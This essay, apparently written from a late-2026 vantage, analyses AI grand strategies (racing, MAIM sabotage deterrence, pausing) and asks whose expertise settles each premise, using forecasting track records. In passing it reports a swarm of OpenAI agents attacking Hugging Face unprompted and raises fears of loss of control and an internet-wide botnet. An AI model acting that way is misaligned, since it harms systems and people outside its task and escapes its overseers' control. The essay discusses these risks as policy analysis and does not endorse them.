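# Capability Forecasters and Strategists: Whose Judgment Counts on Which Parts of AI Grand Strategy

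## What does a grand strategy for AI claim, and who is asked to judge it?

A grand strategy is a state's overall plan for using its military, economic and diplomatic means to secure its long-term aims. The textbook example is containment, in which the United States used alliances, foreign aid, trade restrictions and a nuclear arsenal for about four decades to keep Soviet power from spreading. Researchers, executives and officials now propose grand strategies for artificial intelligence, which are plans for what a government should do about machines that may match and then surpass humans at most intellectual work. These plans depend on claims about the machines (how fast they improve, how far ahead one country can get) and about governments (how a rival reacts, whether an ally keeps its commitments). Few people know both subjects well, so a legislator or voter who wants to judge a plan has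 to decide whose judgment to trust on each part.

The plans draw their vocabulary from computer science and nuclear strategy. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that outdid the best mathematicians, programmers and negotiators at their own jobs would qualify, but a chess engine doesn't, because it beats people only at chess. Strategy papers use this narrow sense, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, because the president thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If this takes three months, the contest may be over before a country six months behind gets there, whereas fifteen years would give that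 country time to copy, spy and negotiate.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could achieve its aims against any rival. A state that alone could locate every enemy submarine and shoot down every enemy missile would come close to having one. A large lead is not always decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries in many ways while their nuclear weapons still protected them from the worst outcomes.

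Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain, as NATO does when it promises that an attack on one member will bring in the rest. Escalation means a conflict becoming more dangerous, as when one country disables a datacentre with a cyberattack and the other replies with a missile. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Submarines provide this ability because they can hide at sea, where an attacker can't find and destroy them.

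Two further terms come from philosophy. Epistemic authority is the standing that gives others reason to adopt someone's judgment on a question in place of, or ahead of, their own. A person has it only on particular questions. A radiologist has it over a patient about a shadow on a scan, but not about whether the patient should spend his savings on treatment. Deference is adopting an expert's judgment, wholly or in part, because it is the expert's. A patient who can't read the scan but accepts the radiologist's diagnosis is deferring.

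In autumn 2026 governments and companies were making decisions that depended on these judgments. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Late that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes fresh friction at the time over American restrictions on advanced chips. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. On 30 November Amodei announced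 that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it had put off training its next model from November to January at the earliest.

### Three families of proposal

One family of proposals tells the leading state to race to a secure lead. Trump's public position in September was close to this. He said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

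1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The state that leads today can stay ahead until then, because its rival can't copy, steal or buy its way level.
3. The rival will push on whatever anyone else does, so restraint gains nothing.
4. The rival will not mount an effective attack while it watches itself lose.
5. So the leading state should build as fast as it can and keep the best chips out of its rival's hands.

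Someone can accept part of this argument without accepting all of it. For example, they can think that superintelligence would confer enormous power and still reject the race, because a rival who believes the same thing may do something drastic. This is more or less the position of the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and they recommend deterrence.

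Their proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter one another's bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage. If one state's project succeeds, its rivals' survival depends on its goodwill, and if it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Either way, its rivals have reason to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they also have the means, because sabotage is relatively easy: spies could quietly degrade a training run, hackers could attack the facility, and in the extreme case missiles could destroy it. Each state knows this about the others, so none dares make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, though others have disputed that. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, site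 datacentres far from cities and allow some transparency into them. They also want states to keep AI chips away from terrorists and build up their own chip manufacturing.

They support the claim about rivals with historical evidence. For example, they note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States didn't strike, so the case is better evidence that leaders consider preventive attacks than that they carry them out. This matters because a threat of sabotage deters rivals only if they believe it.

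The remaining family consists of proposals to pause or slow AI development, preferably by agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was the best-known statement of this position that autumn, and it gave two reasons. First, Amodei wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

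His argument from these dangers to a slowdown depends on the extra time being useful. He concedes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. But he thinks another year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. He also needs other developers to slow down, so he proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments that takes into account how hard it is to check their compliance.

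In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. So his case for slowing down includes a premise that could also support racing. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls in place while it talks to China. OpenAI took a somewhat different position at about the same time in *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and asks developers to show adequate safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability.

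Some critics think all of this falls far short. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to advising a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon to slow from 90 km/h to about 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei's essay had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Part of the disagreement is technical: how close AI is to a dangerous level of capability, and whether careful engineering can keep a system safe at that level. But Amodei also objects that others would carry on if the Americans stopped, which Häggström's analogy of a single driver leaves out.

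### The experts

A capability forecaster estimates what AI systems will be able to do and when. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work from building them, but that doesn't necessarily make them good at predicting dates. Forecasting specialists practise putting probabilities on events, or measure past progress and extend the trend, often without having trained a large model. Laboratory staff see models months before the public does. When Amodei says that progress sped up over the summer, he is relying partly on what he can observe inside his own company. Outsiders have mostly had to take such statements on trust, but that has begun to change. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

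A strategist is someone trained in how states behave, through international relations, security studies, area studies or government practice. Deterrence theorists ask what makes a threat believable and what makes a crisis escalate out of control. China specialists study speeches, party documents and bureaucratic politics. Former officials have experience negotiating with other governments. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* illustrates these different skills through the comments it collected on the planned US-China channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, focused on procedure. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson, a security scholar at the Brookings Institution, separated accidents from deliberate attacks and said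 that anything involving nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, assessed the politics and thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

Earlier diplomacy between the U.S. and China shows most clearly what a former official can add, because no test of a model's abilities would have predicted its outcomes. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an American delegation that went to Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes. The Chinese side treated worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then national security advisor, says that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Yet in November of that year the two governments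 agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Even finding out what two leaders have agreed can take this kind of skill. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's statement could be a vaguer version of the same pledge, or no pledge about weapons at all.

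The groups overlap. Schmidt, for example, ran a technology company and later chaired a US government commission on AI and national security. Strategists also often argue with one another about the technology itself. RAND, the American policy research institute, says that debates on transformative AI often stem from disagreements about timelines, capabilities and risks. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for a position that doesn't require settling those disagreements first. They argue that, whichever camp is right, humanity needs an arrangement in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability among rival powers to build it.

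Members of both groups have interests at stake. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and they had fallen below their offering price the week before Amodei's second essay. OpenAI says that its pause in September significantly hurt its competitive position, and it wants shared standards so that caution does not put a company at a disadvantage. That is a reasonable aim, but it would also benefit any company that had slowed down while its competitors hadn't. Amodei lists as one merit of coordinated pacing that developers would not have to sacrifice commercial advantage. Albergotti (2026) goes further in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* and treats the whole subject as one of commercial positioning. But the same companies earn money by selling better models, which also gives them a reason to move fast, so it is hard to infer much from their commercial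 interests. Independent forecasters have a different stake, since their reputations depend on predictions they have already made.

Strategists also have interests that could bias their judgment. Some of a consultant's clients may do business in China. Sullivan served in the White House that held the 2024 talks, so he has a reason to think them worth reviving. Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University, says in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the two presidents have already reached consensus on a range of issues, but Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and would be unlikely to print the opposite view. None of this makes a claim false, but it is a reason to look for someone who holds the same view and gains nothing by it.

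### Four answers

Suppose a legislator's aide is advising on a bill to slow frontier AI development and has to judge the claim that China would use the delay to overtake the United States. The size of the American lead bears on how soon China could overtake, but it doesn't settle whether Beijing would try, or whether it would sign an agreement and keep it. The aide could defer to capability forecasters throughout if she thought the technology outweighed everything else, so that the politics hardly mattered once she knew the takeoff speed and the size of the lead. The AI commentator thezvi reasons a little like this about China in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and that the worry about China would be manageable if it were the only one.

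She could instead defer to strategists on every question. States have faced frightening new weapons before, and someone who has studied how leaders behaved then may expect them to behave similarly now. McGuire, for example, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Someone like him is well placed to judge what Beijing believes, but his experience in government gives him less of an advantage in judging how close China really is, which depends on chips, data and algorithms.

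Having forecasters judge the length of the lead and strategists judge Beijing's reaction works less well when a claim requires both kinds of judgment. A strategist who wants to predict what China will accept next year, for example, needs a forecast of what the models will be able to do by then. The Chinese delegation that dismissed runaway AI in 2024 was reacting to that year's models. By May 2026, the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model that American officials and industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon, had alarmed Washington and Beijing enough to revive interest in an emergency channel.

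Finally, the aide could judge the arguments herself and accept the ones that seem strongest. That would protect her from other people's interests, and she might notice when a confident speaker goes beyond what he knows. But she would be an amateur on both halves of the problem. She has to rely on her own judgment to some extent anyway, because she can't defer to anyone until she has decided whom to believe, and an expert's advice about whom to believe is only worth taking if she already trusts the expert.

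## Which premises call for which kind of expertise?

The aide has to judge the claim that China would use an American slowdown to overtake the United States. This is several claims in one, about how far behind China is now, how quickly its developers could close the gap, what Beijing would do with the opportunity, and how bad it would be if China ended up ahead. She can sort them by asking what evidence would change the answer to each one and who has the training to read that evidence.

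A capability premise is a claim whose truth depends on what AI systems can do, how fast they improve or what they need to run. If test results, chip counts or training costs would change the answer, the premise is of this kind. One example is the size of China's lag. The truth of a strategic premise depends on how governments, militaries or alliances perceive and act. A claim about what Beijing would do with a delay is strategic, and the evidence for it includes party documents, budgets and China's record under earlier agreements, which China specialists study professionally.

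Settling a mixed premise takes both kinds of knowledge. For example, two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long stretch before advanced AI arrives, when states can only guess at what their rivals have, so getting through it quickly might help. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Choosing between their views requires knowing how often rushed systems fail and how governments behave when they are unsure of each other's strength.

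The remaining premises are value judgments. Suppose two legislators agree on every fact and forecast, including a 5% chance that a race ends in nuclear war and a 30% chance that a pause leaves China dominant. They can still disagree about which risk is worse to run, and more evidence about chips or Beijing won't settle it. A strategist can tell them roughly how many people the war would kill, which ought to affect their view. But after that, the strategist has no more standing than they do to weigh those deaths against a loss of national power.

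Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) was an earlier attempt at a similar division. Dafoe split research on governing AI into three clusters and explained them using the example of building a city. The "technical landscape" covers the inputs and constraints, such as the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers the competing motives of developers, residents and businesses, and "ideal governance" covers the master plan they would agree on if they could cooperate. The technical cluster calls for training in fields including AI, economic modelling, statistics and technology forecasting, and the political one for training in domestic politics, international relations and national security. For questions about values, Dafoe wanted scholars of ethics, psychology, public opinion, culture and religion.

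Dafoe's clusters differ from the four classes in two ways. First, he has no mixed cluster, and says instead that most work in any cluster will have to engage with the others. That is enough for a researcher choosing a subject, who can read related work, but someone deciding whom to believe needs to know which claims require two kinds of expert. Second, much of his ideal governance cluster concerns questions other than values, such as voting rules and constitutional design. Political scientists know a good deal about these, and Dafoe recommends recruiting them over trying to reinvent good government.

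### The sabotage argument, premise by premise

MAIM makes a good worked example because someone has already broken it into steps and put a number on each. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. Slightly simplified, his version runs:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
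2. If so, China will sabotage American AI projects to prevent it (about 60%).
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).
4. So the United States will not develop superintelligence on its own.

Delaney considers China to have lost nearly all its power only if the Communist Party has fallen or the country is no longer a great power. He counts the premise about sabotage as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months.

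Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney says that he is taking the premises as "largely independent", but he doesn't need to, and they clearly aren't. Two claims are independent if learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged, whereas a China that doesn't fear for its power has little reason to attack datacentres. The multiplication needs conditional probabilities:

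P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

This holds however closely the claims are connected. Delaney's numbers fit it because he states the later premises with an "if".

The "if" matters when someone asks an expert. Suppose China would never attack unless it expected to lose its power, and the aide asks a China specialist only how likely sabotage is. A specialist who agreed with Delaney about everything would say 42%, which is 0.7 × 0.6, because he has already allowed for the chance that China isn't worried. If the aide replaced the 60% in the calculation with his 42%, she would count that doubt twice and get about 18%. She would also go wrong if she changed one number and left the others alone. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to hit back, so news that makes American retaliation more likely should lower her figures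 for both sabotage and backing down.

The 25% is the chance that sabotage causes a six-month delay and the United States then backs down. Delaney describes it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but he defines the sabotage premise to include a six-month delay, so the chance of that delay should be at least 42%. The 25% also excludes a case he mentions in passing, in which Washington foresees the sabotage and never races, so the threat works without an attack.

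Each premise rests on further claims that need different experts. For example, Delaney's main reason for the premise about what China will expect is that a small American lead could grow quickly once AI systems do the research that improves AI. This is a claim about capabilities, and the evidence comes from measuring how much AI speeds up research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that years of progress could happen in months or less, but acknowledges that much uncertainty remains. AI researchers are divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), so asking the right experts may not settle the question.

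The premise that a lead in AI can be turned into power over China is harder to classify, because China has nuclear weapons. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable all of them, since China can keep its command systems off any network, and dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to retaliate. This claim is mixed because it depends both on what the AI could find and break and on how a frightened state would hide and handle its forces.

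China also has to notice what is happening. Delaney expects a takeoff lasting months to years, which would probably give it time. A much faster one could catch Beijing unawares, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead. Forecasters can estimate how fast takeoff would be, but intelligence analysts and security engineers are needed to judge how well China can see into American laboratories. Beijing would also have to interpret what it saw. Delaney says that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. A machine-learning researcher can say whether the doubters are right, but has no special knowledge of how many there are or whether Xi listens to them.

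The premise about sabotage also rests on both strategic and technical claims. Delaney's list of possible attacks runs from hacking, through the assassination of researchers, to nuclear detonations high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. The main reason for China to hold back is fear of escalation. That is a strategic claim, and the evidence for it is that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. But the risk of escalation also depends on a technical fact. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles apparently can't deliver a strike that Americans would know to be non-nuclear, so a conventional attack could look like the start of a nuclear one. Checking this takes a missile specialist, not an AI forecaster, so it is better to choose experts by the evidence a claim depends on than by whether the claim sounds scientific.

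China might also hold back because it expects to catch up by copying or stealing American models. Capability forecasters would have to judge whether it could do so with fewer chips, and strategists whether its leaders are confident that it could. Or China might hold back because it trusts an American promise not to overthrow its government. Delaney suggests that the United States could write this promise into the rules its AI systems follow, so that they would refuse to help topple foreign governments and would block attempts to build a system without the restriction. Engineers would have to judge whether such a rule could survive a determined attempt to remove it, and strategists whether Washington would accept the rule and Beijing would believe it.

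The premise that the United States would back down seems to call for expertise in American politics. Delaney thinks the public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, although hawks might see a settlement as weakness. He adds that Washington might not take the threats seriously, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. However, the United States has no need to back down if its projects can survive the attacks. Whether training could continue in hardened underground datacentres, or in many small ones far apart, is largely an engineering question that depends partly on how much a training run slows down when its chips are in different cities.

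The experts disagree about this too. Delaney thinks that computing power is currently very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage, but Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, says that the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. The engineers' answer also changes what the strategists have to consider. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

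None of Delaney's three premises belongs wholly to one kind of expert. He treats whether anyone should want MAIM to work as a separate question. He compares a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a negotiated joint slowdown, and an American race that China doesn't stop. Ranking these depends partly on a capability question, which is how likely researchers are to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) with and without more time. It also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be compared with other disasters, and on whether, and by how much, a future shared with China would be worse than one that the United States dominates. People who agree about the engineering can reach opposite conclusions because they differ on these points. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to a race should want datacentres that are not too well defended, while someone who prefers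 the race should want them hardened in advance.

### What AI can do and what leaders believe it can do

Delaney's premise about China is a claim about what China will expect, which affects who should judge it. Even if an American lead would fade within a few months because rivals would copy the models, Chinese leaders could still expect to be ruined, and attack because of that expectation. This distinction is central to Mueller's chapter. He argues that whether deterrence holds depends less on the actual speed of progress towards human-level AI, or the actual consequences of reaching it, than on what decision-makers believe about them.

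If he is right, some premises that look technical are really strategic. Whether superintelligence would let the United States destroy China's missiles before launch is a mixed question, but whether Chinese leaders think it would is a strategic one, and a China specialist could get that right while being badly wrong about superintelligence. Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that if either power thinks the other is on the verge of superintelligence, it may fear subjugation, and that great powers with such fears have sometimes started preventive wars. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. As early as 2018, Dafoe warned that the mere perception of AI's military potential could set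 off a massively funded race.

Beliefs can also make an attack less likely. Mueller says Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach advanced AI first, expecting to make better use of it afterwards, and might doubt that Washington could control a system owned by a private laboratory. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers, having no experience of superintelligence, will dismiss it as science fiction. This would reduce the risk of a preventive war, but it would also lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control of the AI. Nobody could predict from the state of the technology alone which of these attitudes a particular government will have.

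Mueller therefore thinks the country in the lead should avoid overselling what AI could do for its military, though he admits that the US government has little influence here compared with companies that promote their products to attract investment. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also blame the race on expectations, in this case that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. This plan is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on knowing whether the expectations are correct.

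Even given Mueller's distinction, capability forecasters can help answer questions about rivals. Leaders' beliefs respond to events, as Beijing's did to the debut of Mythos, and Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, so a good forecast of what AI will do next year is also some evidence of what Beijing will believe the year after. Beliefs may explain why a state attacks, but whether the attack succeeds depends on how well engineers have protected the target. And an AI system with goals its makers never intended would be just as dangerous if every government thought it was safe.

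### A race and a pause

The same sorting works for the other two families of proposal, a race to a secure lead and a treaty to pause development. The table lists the main premises behind each.

| Strategy | Premise | Class | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | The first state to superintelligence gains a decisive advantage | Mixed | What AI could do against weapons and economies; how rivals would protect theirs |
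| Race | The leader can stay ahead | Mostly capability | Chip supply, rates of improvement, how fast rivals copy or steal models |
| Race | The rival will race whatever others do | Strategic | Its spending, internal debates and reactions to earlier restraint |
| Race | The rival won't stop the leader by force | Mixed | How well datacentres withstand attack; how the rival weighs the risk of war |
| Race | The winner can control what it builds | Capability | Tests of whether training produces the intended goals |
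| Race | Winning is worth the risk of war or accident | Value judgment | Nothing in either group's field |
| Pause | AI will soon be dangerous if nobody slows down | Capability | Measured abilities and failures of new models |
| Pause | Extra time would make AI safer | Mostly capability | Progress in safety research; how developers use the time |
| Pause | Inspectors could catch cheating | Mixed | Detection methods; how much access states would allow |
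| Pause | The rival would sign and comply | Strategic | Its interests and its record under other agreements |
| Pause | Safety is worth delaying AI's benefits | Value judgment | Nothing in either group's field |

People who argue for racing often leave out the premise about control. Rendall and colleagues think any analysis without it is "drastically incomplete", because a state could win the race and then lose control of the winning system. The strategic consequences of superintelligence would then depend on the AI's goals, and knowing how states behave would help much less in predicting those consequences.

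The premise that extra time would make AI safer is mostly, but not entirely, about capability. Dafoe set out a range of views on how hard safety might be. On the easy view, preventing catastrophe adds 1–10% to the cost of developing a system. On the medium view it adds 10–100%, and on the hardest it costs more than the development itself. If the easy view is right, a pause may not be needed for long, and if the hardest one is right, a year may achieve little. But on the medium view, the outcome depends on whether companies spend the money. They might already have good enough reasons to, they might have them only after a few accidents, or competition and overconfidence might keep them from ever spending it. Someone who studies regulation or industrial accidents may know more about that than someone who trains models.

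The treaty's clearest mixed premise is that cheating can be caught. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look nearly the same and both are spread through the economy, so inspectors would need access intrusive enough to expose commercial and military secrets. This objection is stronger against a ban on military AI than against a pause on all training above a certain size, because inspectors of a pause wouldn't have to tell military models from civilian ones. But they would still need to get into the datacentres. Engineers might find ways to check a training run without revealing what is in it, and strategists would then have to judge whether either government would let the inspectors in.

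Strategic premises, like forecasts, can go out of date. Dafoe thought agreements would be harder to reach on AI than in other fields because compliance would be harder to define and verify and the temptation to cheat would be greater. He saw hope in the relationship between China and the West, which in 2018 he called relatively cooperative by the standards of past arms races. By November 2026 the United States and China were quarrelling over chip restrictions, so anyone relying on his assessment would need a China specialist to redo that part.

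Some of the answers bear on both strategies. A race makes most sense if China will press ahead regardless, and a treaty works only if China would sign and comply, so evidence that China is determined to race strengthens the case for racing and weakens the case for a treaty. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the case for racing is weaker, but the case for a treaty is only somewhat stronger, because a government that isn't racing may still refuse to admit inspectors.

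## How reliable are capability forecasters on their own questions?

The size of China's lag and the pace of AI progress are capability premises, so the aide should take them to a capability forecaster. That only helps if capability forecasters are good at judging them. Kahneman and Klein came from rival traditions, one that catalogued experts' errors and one that studied their skill, and expected to disagree on many issues. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had the chance to learn its regularities, which in practice means getting repeated feedback. The expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition can be trusted. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s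 that expert skill is real but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

A weather forecaster meets both conditions. Pressure and wind behave this year much as they did last year, and she finds out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. Someone who predicts next year's score on an AI test partly meets them, because scores have often followed trends and the answer arrives within months. Someone who predicts takeoff speed gets no feedback, because no takeoff has happened yet. Forecasters of takeoff often rely on explicit models instead of intuition, but those models also need to be checked against outcomes.

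### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, with 172 questions and 169 participants. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier geopolitical tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that now have answers.

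The superforecasters and the specialists both underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems, here in mathematics, general knowledge and reading), the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. But the two groups didn't underestimate technology in general, since both were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable power was $4.50 per kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

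Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had seen a similar failure in a forecasting contest he commissioned. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he recalls that AI's results after the first year fell in the far upper tail of the forecasters' predictions. He says he underestimated progress too.

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected predictions from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened by the end of the year:

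| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
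| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on most of the tests, though some were easier to predict than they look. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%, and the organisers added these figures to the survey several weeks after it opened. The median was less accurate on AI's effects in the world, which matter more than test scores to a government planning around AI. It underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about threefold. The survey's revenue baseline was out of date, but even tripling the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, as the more optimistic respondents would have done, gives $19.2 billion, which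 is still too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them what share of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the best AI would solve. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* therefore concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out in the comments that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the four best earlier models had solved three between them. The experts were still wrong, but with so few problems, a few extra solutions can look like several years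 of progress.

The panel did no better in the spring. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The record then stood at 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos. Most of the gain the experts expected over eight months had occurred in under three weeks. Anthropic had announced Mythos before the survey opened, so an attentive panellist could have anticipated some of this gain.

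### Forecasts that ran too fast

The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, it describes AI taking over coding in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they made the story more detailed knowing this made it less likely. It is therefore fair to grade the scenario's pace as Kokotajlo's central guess, but not to treat every event in it as a prediction.

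The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Its overall estimate in February 2026 was that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation hit $500 billion about four months later than predicted, though its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

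In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. Part of that rise may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the miss on SWE-bench. The result also depends on the choice of average. In February, averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group deserves credit for publishing all this, but it is still assessing its own predictions.

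The August grading also covers a strategic prediction. *AI 2027* put China's best models about six months behind the American ones, and the measured gap was about seven. But it also predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would pool the country's AI companies into a single effort by mid-2026, and the graders, who say they aren't China experts, see no sign of that.

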